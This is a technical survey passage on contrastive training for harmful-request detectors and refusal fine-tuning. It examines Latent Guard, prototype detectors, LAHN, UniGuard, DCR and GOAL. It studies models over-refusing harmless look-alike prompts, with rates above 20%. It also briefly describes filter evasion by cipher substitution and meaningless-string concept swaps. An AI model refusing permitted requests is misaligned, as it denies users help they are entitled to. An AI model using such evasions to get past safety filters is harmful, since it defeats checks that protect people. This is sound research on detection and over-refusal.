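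Their loss is also one-sided because it uses safe prompts only as negatives. It doesn't pull safe prompts together, so they can lie anywhere far enough from the forbidden concepts. Developers can get the same effect with SupCon by using only harmful requests as anchors. This keeps every comparison between a harmful and a harmless request, because the harmful one can be the anchor.

A one-sided loss suits the variety of harmless requests, but it makes the classifier treat anything unfamiliar as harmless by default. The classifier will probably pass a harmless question about beekeeping, but it may also pass a request for help with a kind of harm that is missing from its training data. Tests of a one-sided classifier therefore need to include harmful topics left out of training.

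## Contrastive training of separate detectors

Several research teams have used contrastive losses in detectors that run beside the answering model. Most of these detectors beat their baselines, but this is weak evidence that the loss helped if the baselines were also trained on different data. Few papers include the more informative comparison between two versions of the same detector, trained on the same examples with and without the contrastive term.

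### Matching prompts to listed concepts

Latent Guard, the filter for image generators, reuses the generator's text encoder (CLIP) without changing it. Liu and colleagues add one small trainable layer with 1.3 million parameters. The layer takes a prompt and one forbidden concept, and gives more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept. The filter repeats this for every concept on its list.

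The training data cover 578 concepts. For each concept, Mixtral wrote short unsafe prompts and then a safe version of each, which serves as the matched negative. The researchers told Mixtral to remove anything violent, sexual, hateful or negative and to make the result very positive. Few of the safe prompts are therefore likely to contain an alarming word, so the filter gets little training on harmless prompts that do, such as "guests at a murder mystery party". The safe prompts are hard negatives only in the loose sense that they share a subject with the unsafe ones.

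The next table gives accuracy in percent on 145 concepts that were on the filter's list but not in its training data. In the last column, an attacker has replaced the concept with a meaningless string that CLIP encodes in nearly the same way.

| Method | Concept named | Synonym used | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| 7B language model | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
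| Latent Guard | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

Latent Guard recognises synonyms and disguised concepts that a word list misses. But the word list performs better when the prompt names the concept, which would be impossible if many of the safe prompts also contained forbidden words. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, so their results don't show whether Latent Guard avoids the keyword shortcut.

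### Prototypes in place of a classifier

Qiu and Li fine-tune a small general-purpose sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, with CoSENT loss on about 16,000 pairs from each dataset. They don't describe any search for hard pairs. With a batch size of 8, the loss can emphasise only the few hard pairs that happen to be in the same batch.

The detector then compares a request with the nearest harmful and harmless prototypes. To test this classification method, Qiu and Li also trained a linear classifier on the same fine-tuned encoder. The table shows error rates in percent.

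| Test set | Classifier, false positives | Classifier, missed harm | Prototypes, false positives | Prototypes, missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| BeaverTails | 16.8 | 18.6 | 15.1 | 23.1 |
| TomGibbs | 10.7 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 9.9 |

BeaverTails consists of questions with answers, and TomGibbs consists of jailbreak attempts that replace words according to a cipher. The prototypes don't beat the classifier on both error rates in any row. On TomGibbs, they miss eight times as many harmful examples as the classifier at almost the same false-positive rate. Their advantage is that they don't need a separate classifier training set, which reduced the number of labelled examples by 66% to 75% in this experiment. That reduction is partly a result of the experiment's design, because Qiu and Li gave the classifier its own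 set of up to 36,000 examples and didn't test it with fewer.

The detector also beats Llama Guard 3 on WildJailbreak, with 95.2% accuracy compared with 71.2%. But the researchers fine-tuned the encoder on examples from WildJailbreak, which would help almost any method, and used Llama Guard as released.

The paper does report a false-positive rate on harmless look-alikes. It is the 4.9% in the table, since all the WildJailbreak test prompts have jailbreak-like framing. However, the detector had trained on look-alikes of this kind.

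The detector did much worse on TomGibbs, which includes harmless conversations that contain harmful or toxic words. Qiu and Li replayed the conversations turn by turn and counted one as blocked if the detector flagged any turn. When the detector could see earlier user turns, it blocked 45% of the 160 harmless conversations with alarming words and none of the 168 without them. When it saw only the current turn, it blocked 75% and 29%, respectively. Blocking after any flagged turn gives a detector several chances to make a mistake, which may explain part of the difference from WildJailbreak.

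### Splitting the harmful class

Contrastive training can erase the differences between harmful topics, so Qiu and Li tried to restore some of them with a second training stage. They grouped the harmful requests into 4 to 12 clusters and treated requests from different clusters as negatives for each other, while keeping harmful and harmless requests as negatives too. They then trained the encoder further with the same loss and repeated this up to five times, forming new clusters each time.

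The harmful clusters became much more distinct, but detection got worse on two of the three datasets with published checkpoints. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a lower value means that the detector separates the classes less well. For the prototypes, AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails. The linear classifier's AUC fell by only about 0.01 on each.

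One likely reason is that the extra negatives take training away from separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Two harmful requests from neighbouring clusters are often very similar, so CoSENT loss pushes them apart strongly. The clusters come from an algorithm rather than a policy, so the distinctions between them may not be useful.

On complete prompts from TomGibbs, the prototypes' AUC rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.964, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.7%. In the turn-by-turn evaluation, the detector blocked every conversation before refinement, harmless or not. After five rounds, it blocked 22% of the harmless ones and missed 4% of the harmful ones. But the threshold chosen on validation data also rose from 0.25 to 0.60, and a higher threshold could have prevented many of the original false alarms without refinement.

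The turn-by-turn comparison with the linear classifier also depends heavily on when training stops. After four rounds, the classifier was right about 87.6% of conversations and the prototypes about 83.5%. Qiu and Li feature the results after five rounds, when the classifier blocked everything again and fell to 63.4%, while the prototypes reached 89.3%. Swings this large suggest badly placed thresholds more than a lasting advantage for prototypes.

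### Choosing negatives the classifier confuses

The closest tested precedent for hard negatives in a contrastive refusal classifier comes from hate speech detection. In *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) try to detect implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt for a group without slurs or open abuse. Such speech resembles a disguised harmful request. Harmless posts that mention the group are like harmless requests with alarming words, because classifiers tend to treat group names as signs of hate.

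Their method, LAHN, fine-tunes BERT or RoBERTa, a similar model, in these steps:

1. Encode a post twice with different random noise inside the model, and treat the two results as a positive pair.
2. Keep 512 to 2,048 representations of recent posts in a memory, produced by a slowly updated copy of the model.
3. For each anchor, discard every stored post that has the anchor's own label.
4. Multiply the similarity of each remaining post to the anchor by the probability that the classifier gives it the anchor's label.
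5. Use only the 16 to 64 posts with the highest products as negatives.

Suppose the anchor is hateful. A harmless post with a similarity of 0.7 and a predicted 90% probability of being hateful scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Another harmless post with a similarity of 0.8 but a predicted probability of only 20% scores 0.16. LAHN ranks the first higher because it is both similar to the anchor and likely to be misclassified. In the contrastive sense, a hard negative comes from the opposite class to the anchor, so the negatives for a harmless anchor are hateful posts that look harmless.

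Step 4 makes wrong labels more damaging. A hateful post mislabelled as harmless will probably resemble hateful anchors and be classified as hateful, so it will rank near the top.

LAHN's training objective weights the contrastive loss at 0.9 and cross-entropy at 0.1. At test time, LAHN drops the contrastive part and uses the ordinary classification output.

### The same case in several formats

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two losses, but uses them to train a guard to recognise the same harmful request whether it appears as a single prompt, in the middle of a conversation, or in the log of an AI agent that uses software tools. The guard is built on the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. A language model rewrites each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations and agent logs, for a total of 8,482 examples.

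The loss is the sum of cross-entropy, 0.3 times SupCon at a temperature of 0.07, and a third term that discourages overconfidence. In the SupCon term, two versions of the same case are positives for each other if they share a label. Everything else in the batch of 32 is a negative, including harmful examples from other cases, so the SupCon term doesn't pull harmful requests into one cluster. A linear classifier on the representation makes the final prediction.

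Pham and colleagues don't search for hard negatives. The numbers of safe and unsafe agent logs are almost equal, which suggests that most cases have both a safe and an unsafe version. These would make excellent matched pairs, but they may rarely appear in the same batch, because each batch holds two versions from each of 16 groups and the grouping rule guarantees only that positives share a batch.

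After the extra training, the guard improved greatly on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies. On ATBench, which consists of long agent logs, its F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4, about the same as GPT-5.2's. On PolicyGuardBench, where the guard must judge whether an agent broke a stated rule, its F1 rose from 4.3 to 64.8, well below the 87.6 of a guard built for that task.

The extra training barely changed performance on ordinary requests, with average F1 on four prompt sets going from 78.9 to 78.5. The larger version of HaloGuard, trained on matched pairs with cross-entropy alone, has higher reported scores on all four sets, but it is several times the size of this detector and was trained on far more data.

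### Switching the contrastive parts on and off

All four papers include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. The table lists those most relevant to contrastive training. Accuracy and F1 are in percent.

| Detector | Part switched on | Measure | Off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Concept matching in place of a binary classifier | Accuracy, Unsafe Diffusion | 73.7 | 79.4 |
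| Latent Guard | Concept matching in place of a binary classifier | Accuracy, I2P++ | 65.4 | 70.1 |
| Latent Guard | All safe prompts as negatives | AUC, synonyms | 0.607 | 0.914 |
| LAHN | Ordinary supervised contrastive loss | F1, average of four datasets | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| LAHN | Full LAHN method | F1, average of four datasets | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| LAHN | Choice of negatives by similarity | F1, Implicit Hate Corpus | 79.0 | 80.0 |
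| LAHN | Weighting by the classifier's confusion | F1, Implicit Hate Corpus | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| UniGuard | Contrastive term | F1, ATBench | 46.7 | 66.0 |
| UniGuard | Contrastive term | F1, PolicyGuardBench | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| UniGuard | Contrastive term | F1, DynaBench | 65.5 | 74.8 |
| Prototype detector | No comparison with cross-entropy | – | – | – |

Qiu and Li compare their fine-tuned encoder only with the original one. Fine-tuning raised the prototypes' accuracy by 9 to 18 points and the linear classifier's by 4 to 13. The experiment shows that training on the task helps, but not that a contrastive loss does, because fine-tuning with cross-entropy might have done as well.

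Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a binary classifier that they trained with the same architecture on the same prompts. The classifier did 5 to 6 points worse on two outside datasets. This is reasonable evidence for their approach, but the two models differ in how they reach a verdict as well as in their loss, because Latent Guard also uses its list of concepts at test time. The researchers also tuned Latent Guard's threshold on each outside dataset. They don't say whether they did the same for the classifier, and they give no AUC for it.

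The large effect of safe prompts is even harder to attribute to hard negatives. That experiment removed every safe prompt from the loss, matched or not, so the filter was trained without any safe prompts. It was then tested on recognising safe prompts that Mixtral had written in the same very positive style. Replacing each matched prompt with a safe prompt on another subject would have isolated the effect of matching.

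LAHN provides the best evidence on hard negatives, and the gains are modest. An ordinary contrastive loss added an average of 0.7 points to cross-entropy's score, and LAHN added 2.7. These averages cover two encoders and two training sets, each tested on one familiar dataset and three unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement is on unfamiliar data. For BERT trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of tweets, LAHN gained 0.9 points on the corpus itself and an average of 4.1 on the other three datasets.

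Kim and colleagues tested the effect of selecting negatives only on data similar to the training data, where there was little to gain. The version with a memory but no selection scored 79.0 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, below the 79.95 that RoBERTa scored with cross-entropy alone. Selecting negatives by similarity raised the score to 79.95, matching that baseline, and weighting them by confusion added another 0.6. These results may also mean that the contrastive loss slightly hurt performance until the researchers chose its negatives well.

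They also tried three values each for temperature, memory size and number of negatives. Picking the best of up to 27 versions on validation data could account for a few tenths of a point. The paper reports F1 and accuracy but no false-positive rates, so even the larger gains might partly reflect a different trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

UniGuard's gains appear much larger. Pham and colleagues report that the contrastive term adds an average of 20.5 points with the confidence term present. But the confidence term lowers F1 when used without the contrastive term, which inflates the difference. The rows in the table leave out the confidence term, and the average gain there is 13.5 points.

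Some of that gain may come from flagging more examples. On a test set where half the examples are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. UniGuard's scores on the first two tests are 66.0 and 66.8. The paper gives neither the share of unsafe examples in these tests nor any false-positive rates. The guard probably isn't flagging everything, but its F1 alone can't rule out a large shift in that direction. An AUC would have shown whether the guard had become better at separating safe from unsafe examples, because it doesn't depend on the flagging threshold.

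The gain also probably doesn't come from the negatives. In another experiment, Pham and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with consistency regularisation, which normally only penalises a model for treating versions of the same example differently. This uses no negatives, yet the average F1 was 68.4, compared with 68.7 for the full system. Triplet loss reached 69.1. The benefit seems to come from linking different formats of the same case, which is useful for agent logs but doesn't help separate a harmful request from its harmless look-alike.

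The same experiments support the worry about forcing each class into one cluster. A loss with prototypes for whole classes gave an average F1 of 49.6, compared with 48.2 without any contrastive term and 65.6 with prototypes for individual cases.

None of these papers compares recall with and without a contrastive term or its hard negatives at a fixed false-positive rate on harmless look-alikes. The claim that contrastive training improves this part of the boundary therefore remains untested for separate refusal classifiers.

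### Speed, new policies and new topics

A contrastive term normally adds no overhead after training. LAHN uses its memory and second encoder only during training, and UniGuard computes similarities only during training. Detection speed depends on the size of the encoder and how the detector classifies an input.

Latent Guard is fast because it reuses the prompt encoding that the image generator needs anyway. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about 1 millisecond and 13 MB of memory, compared with 383 milliseconds for the baseline language model. With thousands of concepts and small batches, the check took up to about 35 milliseconds.

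Latent Guard is also the easiest of the four to update, since the operator only has to edit the list of concepts. Its AUC was 0.944 on concepts that were not in its training data, compared with 0.985 on those that were. However, it depends on the list being complete. Removing a random half of the concepts reduced accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion from 79.4% to 60.0%.

A longer list also raises the risk of false alarms, because a single match blocks a prompt. If each concept wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 10,000, independently of the others, 578 concepts would block 5.6% of harmless prompts and 3,000 would block 26%. Real concepts overlap, so the false-positive rate would rise more slowly, but an operator should measure it again after each large addition.

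UniGuard takes a written policy as part of its input, so an operator can change the policy without retraining. Its main training data contained no custom policies. Adding examples based on PolicyGuardBench's own training policies raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, with little change elsewhere. A developer could add a prototype for a new kind of harm to the prototype detector, but Qiu and Li don't test this.

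All four detectors have trouble with unfamiliar data, but only Latent Guard's test holds out specific harmful topics. The same language model produced those topics and the training concepts, which makes the test fairly easy. Latent Guard's AUC on the two outside datasets was 0.873 and 0.749. Pham and colleagues explicitly make no claim about new kinds of harm.

Qiu and Li trained detectors on each of their four datasets and tested them unchanged on the other three. The average AUC was 0.769 for the prototypes and 0.764 for the linear classifier. The prototypes had a much lower false-positive rate (32.6% compared with 47.3%) but missed more harmful examples (26.0% compared with 16.7%). Qiu and Li describe the prototypes as more robust because their average accuracy was 1.6 points higher. With the AUCs this close, most of the difference probably comes from where the two thresholds fell on the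 new data.

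## Contrastive training inside the answering model

Developers can retrain a separate detector, or move its threshold, without changing the answers the model writes. An answering model that decides for itself when to refuse uses the same weights to write its answers, so training that changes one can affect the other. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Contrastive methods for answering models are meant to prevent this.

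### How refusal spreads to look-alikes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, and the new weights apply to every request, including those that weren't in the training data. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request is *w* · *z*, as in a simple probe, where the representation *z* has length 1. To make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request *z*ₕ, training changes the weights to

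*w* + η*z*ₕ

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The harmful request's refusal score rises by η, and the score of any other request changes by

η (*z*ₕ · *z*)

or η times its cosine similarity to the harmful request. A look-alike with a similarity of 0.9 gets 90% of the increase. A pasta recipe with a similarity of 0.05 gets 5%.

The obvious remedy is to train on the look-alike too, with a helpful answer as the target. A step on the look-alike lowers its score by η, but also lowers the harmful request's score by 0.9η. After one step on each, most of the change cancels out, and the two scores have moved apart by only 0.2η. If the data contain four such harmful requests for every look-alike, the look-alike's score rises at first, by (4 × 0.9 − 1)η = 2.6η. If the similarity were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the look-alike's score would fall from the start. Longer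 training can still separate the two requests, because cross-entropy gives smaller gradients on examples the model already gets right.

The same reasoning works for a large model if gradients replace representations. An example's gradient lists how much each weight should change to make the target reply more likely. After a small step on request *x* with reply *y*,

change in log *p*(*y* | *x*′) ≈ η × gradient for (*x*′, *y*) · gradient for (*x*, *y*)

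If *y* is a refusal and the two gradients point in similar directions, the model becomes more likely to refuse *x*′ as well.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 Huawei paper by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses this account to explain over-refusal. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful prompts, they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% before falling again.

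They then estimated gradient similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The full calculation is too large for models of this size, so they used only the most likely values of the reply's first token, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and barely changed during fine-tuning. Ordinary refusal training apparently doesn't teach the model to treat the two groups differently in this respect. However, the measure shows only how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the model's response to another, not whether it makes refusal more or less likely.

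Chen and colleagues tested the direction. For 200 held-out look-alikes, they calculated

margin = log *p*(refusal) − log *p*(helpful answer)

and checked whether a training step on harmful prompts should raise it. A condition that guarantees a rise, at least for small steps, held for 70% to 84% of the look-alikes, depending on the model and the stage of training. But when the researchers took the step and measured the margin again, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37. Gradient similarity therefore seems to explain why refusal spreads to most look-alikes, but it is a poor guide to which ones it affects most.

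Part of the problem is that refusals are repetitive. Chen and colleagues computed gradients for 200 harmful prompts with refusals as targets and found that 10 directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' combined squared length. The figure was 57% when they paired the same refusals with ordinary prompts, and 29% when they paired the ordinary prompts with helpful answers. So the shared wording of refusals makes the gradients line up, and harmful prompts make them line up further. Helpful answers to look-alike prompts push the model in more varied directions than refusals do.

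### DCR: separating look-alikes before refusal training

If refusal spreads because harmful prompts and look-alikes are similar inside the model, one solution is to make them less similar before teaching the model to refuse. Lu and colleagues call their version Discernment via Contrastive Refinement, or DCR. It has four steps:

1. Take the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants.
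2. Freeze all the layers after a middle one, which is layer 13 in the Qwen models and layer 15 in Llama 3 8B.
3. Train the earlier layers with Circle loss on the activations at that middle layer, with look-alikes and harmful prompts as the two classes.
4. Fine-tune the model to refuse in the ordinary way, with the same 20,000 instructions and 1,000 refusals as before. None of these harmful prompts appeared in step 3.

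The sampler balances the two groups so that every batch contains negative pairs. Lu and colleagues also change the weights in Circle loss so that pairs already meeting their targets have no effect. With *m* = 0.25, the loss stops pushing a harmful prompt and a look-alike apart once their similarity falls below 0.25. A small amount of ordinary language-model training, weighted at 0.001, helps preserve the model's other abilities.

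The contrastive stage takes roughly 50 to 70 steps, with 750 prompts, a batch size of 32 and two or three passes through the data. It used less than a minute of GPU time, compared with 18 to 24 minutes for the refusal training that followed.

The contrastive stage only changes where the model places look-alikes in its representation space. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on look-alikes, it uses no answers to them, and it relies on the ordinary instructions in step 4 to keep the model helpful.

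### Does separating activations separate gradients?

Circle loss acts on activations, but the account of spreading refusal is about gradients. Lu and colleagues offer a theorem to connect them. In words, the gradient similarity of two requests is at most a constant times a weighted similarity of their activations at the chosen layer, plus some error terms. When the later layers are frozen, it reads

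gradient similarity ≤ *c* × *h*′ᵀ*Qh* + small error

where *h* and *h*′ are the activations, *Q* determines how much each part of them counts, and *c* depends on how sensitive the later layers are.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The later layers don't overreact to small changes in the activations.
- The gradients of the earlier layers are roughly a linear function of the activations at the chosen layer.
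- The later layers stay frozen or barely change during the contrastive stage.
- The quantities involved stay within fixed limits. The main text applies this to the activations, while the proof applies it to the gradients of the later layers.

These are plausible simplifications, but the published proof has a gap. It first shows that gradient similarity is at most *c* times the product of two lengths, one for each request. It then replaces that product with the weighted similarity, which is never larger and usually smaller. If both lengths are 1 and the weighted similarity is 0.2, this step requires 1 to be at most 0.2. The proof does establish a limit that depends on the size of the gradients, but separating the activations need not lower that limit.

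The weighting raises a similar difficulty. Lu and colleagues argue that Circle loss, which lowers ordinary similarity, will also lower weighted similarity unless *Q* is very unusual. But some coordinates matter more than others in any real model, and unequal weights can make the two similarities differ. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is 0, but if the first coordinate counts ten times as much as the second, their weighted similarity is (10 − 1) / 11 = 0.82.

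The frozen case also covers only the contrastive stage. Refusal spreads during the next stage, and Lu and colleagues don't say that the later layers stay frozen then.

The measurements are more encouraging. After the contrastive stage, gradient similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially, while other similarities changed little. However, the look-alikes in this test came from XSTest, and the contrastive stage had trained on all 250 of them. A drop on new look-alikes would have been better evidence that the model had learned a general distinction.

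### The same look-alikes as ordinary data

The most useful comparison in the DCR paper is with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same 250 look-alikes. The next table gives results in percent. Compliance is the share of look-alikes that the model answers, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. The four-set average covers OR-Bench, CoCoNot, OKTest and PHTest. It excludes XSTest because both methods used it for training. Safety is the share of replies to 938 harmful prompts that Llama Guard judged safe. SCANS is a rival method that adds or subtracts a direction associated with refusal in the model's activations as it runs, depending on how a separate classifier labels the prompt.

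| Model | Measure | Refusal training only | Look-alikes added as data | DCR | SCANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | OR-Bench compliance | 72 | 69 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Four-set average | 77.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Safety | 72 | 77 | 81 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OR-Bench compliance | 34 | 53 | 71 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four-set average | 72.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 |
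| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | 95 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | OR-Bench compliance | 59 | 59 | 85 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four-set average | 81.8 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety | 93 | 91 | 91 | 88 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, adding the look-alikes as data cut the false-positive rate on OR-Bench from 66% to 47%, and DCR cut it to 29%. Safety stayed within one point, or about nine prompts. If the model had become more willing to answer everything, safety would have fallen further, so DCR seems to have made it better at separating harmful prompts from look-alikes. On the other two models, adding the look-alikes as ordinary data didn't change the four-set average, while DCR raised it by about 10 points.

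These compliance rates come from a filter that looks for refusal phrases. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smallest model with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges, and DCR still scored higher than both ordinary versions on every set of look-alikes.

The harmful prompts are a weaker part of the test. They come from AdvBench and four smaller collections, and they aren't close counterparts of the look-alikes. A model could do well on them and still start answering harmful requests that closely resemble harmless ones.

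The two methods also weren't trained on equal terms. The 250 look-alikes made up only 1.2% of the ordinary training data, which contained four times as many harmful prompts as look-alikes. In DCR's contrastive stage, the sampler drew look-alikes and harmful prompts in balanced numbers. DCR also used 500 extra harmful prompts, and its contrastive stage changed all the weights up to the middle layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Repeating the look-alikes in the ordinary data until they made up a larger share would have been a stronger baseline. Without that baseline, part of DCR's advantage could come from seeing look-alikes in a larger share of its training examples.

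### What DCR costs, and where SCANS does better

DCR can make the answers worse. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each model's replies with those of the model that had only refusal training, which scores 50.0 by definition. DCR won 45.8% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B and 46.0% on Llama 3 8B, though it won 51.8% on the smallest model. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy also fell from 45% to 39% on the science questions in OpenBookQA, from 56% to 51% on the harder ARC questions, and from 61% to 59% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Qwen2.5 7B gained 8 points on the same ARC questions.

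More contrastive training increases the benefit but lowers reply quality. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, five passes through the data instead of three raised the four-set average from 88.3% to 91.0%, but the win rate on reply quality fell from 51.8% to 44.3%. In Lu and colleagues' numbers, five passes gave better compliance than three on four of the five sets of look-alikes, although they describe three passes as best on all five. The exception is OR-Bench, where the 93% reported for three passes may be a typo, because the main results give 83%.

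They also varied the number of harmful prompts per look-alike in the contrastive stage. Compliance on XSTest was 85% with one, 98% with two and 92% with five. They suggest that too few harmful prompts cover too little of the harmful class, while too many weaken the effect of the look-alikes.

SCANS complies with more look-alikes than DCR in four of the fifteen comparisons: OR-Bench for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B, PHTest for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and OKTest for Qwen2.5 7B. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest model, SCANS has 65% safety compared with DCR's 81%, so it may simply refuse less. The OKTest result is stronger evidence for SCANS, because it answered 97% of the look-alikes and DCR 94% when both had 94% safety.

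Another steering method, Surgical, removes a direction associated with false refusals. On Qwen2.5 7B, it matched DCR's four-set average of 88.0% but scored one point lower on safety. Its replies were also of lower quality, with a win rate of 35.7%. Compared with these methods, DCR combines high compliance and safety with less damage to the answers, though it does not score highest on every test.

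### GOAL: changing the gradients directly

DCR separates representations in the hope that this will also separate the gradients. GOAL (Gradient Orthogonalization with contrAstive Learning), a method from Chen and colleagues, works on both representations and gradients.

They began by checking where in the model harmful prompts and look-alikes differ. In Llama 2 7B, they trained a linear probe at several layers to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 look-alikes, and measured its AUC:

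| Layer | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model separates the two groups best at layer 13, and they overlap more in later layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes it harder to maintain a clear boundary. The overlap could also be a result of refusal rather than a cause. Before further training, this model answered only 26% of the hard OR-Bench look-alikes, so for most of them its last layers were producing the same words as for a harmful prompt. Either way, the middle layers contain the information needed to tell many look-alikes from harmful prompts.

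GOAL fine-tunes on harmful prompts with refusals, ordinary prompts with answers, and look-alikes with answers. Before training, it computes the gradients of 200 harmful prompts and finds the 10 directions that account for most of their combined squared length. Chen and colleagues call the space spanned by these directions the refusal subspace. During training, GOAL removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies in this subspace:

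new gradient = *g* − *Pg*

where *P* is the projection onto the refusal subspace. The gradients of harmful and ordinary prompts stay as they are.

Training on a helpful answer can also make a refusal to the same prompt more likely, because the gradients for the two responses can partly agree. Suppose that along one direction in the subspace, the gradient for the helpful answer has a component of 1 and the gradient for a refusal has a component of 2. A step on the helpful answer raises its own log-probability by 1 × 1 = 1 unit along that direction but raises the refusal's by 2 × 1 = 2, so the model leans further towards refusal. Removing that component from the helpful answer's gradient prevents this.

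Chen and colleagues found that the corresponding condition held for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes. For the rest, the projection may remove something useful. They also found that the choice of subspace matters. On Llama 2 7B, average compliance on five sets of look-alikes was 85.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the refusal subspace raised this to 87.4%. Removing 10 random directions lowered it to 81.1%, and removing the main directions of ordinary prompts lowered it to 73.1%.

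A simpler way to limit the spread of refusal is to give harmful prompts less weight in training. When Chen and colleagues halved that weight, average compliance reached 87.5%, almost the same as with the projection. But the share of safe replies on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, fell from 96% to 86%, compared with 95% for the projection. Halving the weight therefore reduced false alarms but increased missed harm, while the projection improved the trade-off between them.

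### How much each part of GOAL contributes

GOAL's contrastive term applies Circle loss to harmful prompts and look-alikes at the last layer. It updates only the LoRA weights in a middle block of layers, such as 12 to 22 in Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues tested this term and the projection separately on the same 500 training examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. The table gives average compliance in percent on five sets of look-alikes, with the share of safe replies on JailbreakBench in brackets.

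| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 71.7 (90) | 61.9 (96) | 60.0 (96) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 (96) | 85.5 (96) | 84.0 (97) |
| With the contrastive term | 80.6 (95) | 86.3 (96) | 85.1 (96) |
| With the projection | 82.8 (96) | 87.4 (95) | 86.8 (97) |
| With both (GOAL) | 85.7 (97) | 90.9 (96) | 89.7 (97) |

On the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance by about 24 points, and the contrastive term alone added only about one more. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.3 points and the contrastive term another 4.6. The projection was more effective than the contrastive term on all three models, but adding the contrastive term to the projection raised compliance by about 3 more points on each model.

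The one-point gains are small enough that confirming them would take repeated runs. In a separate test with five random seeds, scores on individual sets of look-alikes had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.0 points. The test included ordinary fine-tuning and full GOAL, but not the versions with one part missing. Full GOAL still scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on every set.

GOAL also improved the content of the answers. Three human annotators read replies by Llama 2 7B to 200 look-alikes without knowing which training method had produced each one. They marked 21.5% of replies as refusals after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.0% after GOAL. The share of replies that were both helpful and correct rose from 66.5% to 76.0%. On general knowledge tests, models trained with GOAL scored within a point of the original models, so GOAL avoids most of the drop that DCR causes.

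The choice of layers has a large effect. Training layers 12 to 22 of Llama 2 7B gave the same average compliance as training all 32 layers. Moving the block two layers deeper lowered the average from 90.9% to 80.9%, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the original block. Layers 12 and 13 may be especially important, because the probe separated the two groups best there, but training layer 13 alone gave only 73.6%. A developer using GOAL on another model should test several blocks instead of relying on the selection rule.

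Qwen3 8B, the newest model in the study, had less room to improve because the released version already answered 92.7% of the look-alikes on average. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93.8%, and GOAL raised it to 95.3%.

### Plain data or contrastive pairs?

The two papers report different results for ordinary fine-tuning with look-alikes. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, adding look-alikes raised the four-set average on only one of three models, and contrastive training did much better. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning with look-alikes was a strong baseline, and a contrastive term alone added 1 to 5 points.

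The amount of dilution probably explains much of this. Look-alikes made up 20% of Chen and colleagues' training data, with two harmful prompts for each look-alike. They made up 1.2% of Lu and colleagues' data, with four harmful prompts for each. In the simple model of spreading refusal, the ratio of harmful prompts to look-alikes determines how strongly the harmful prompts outweigh the look-alikes early in training.

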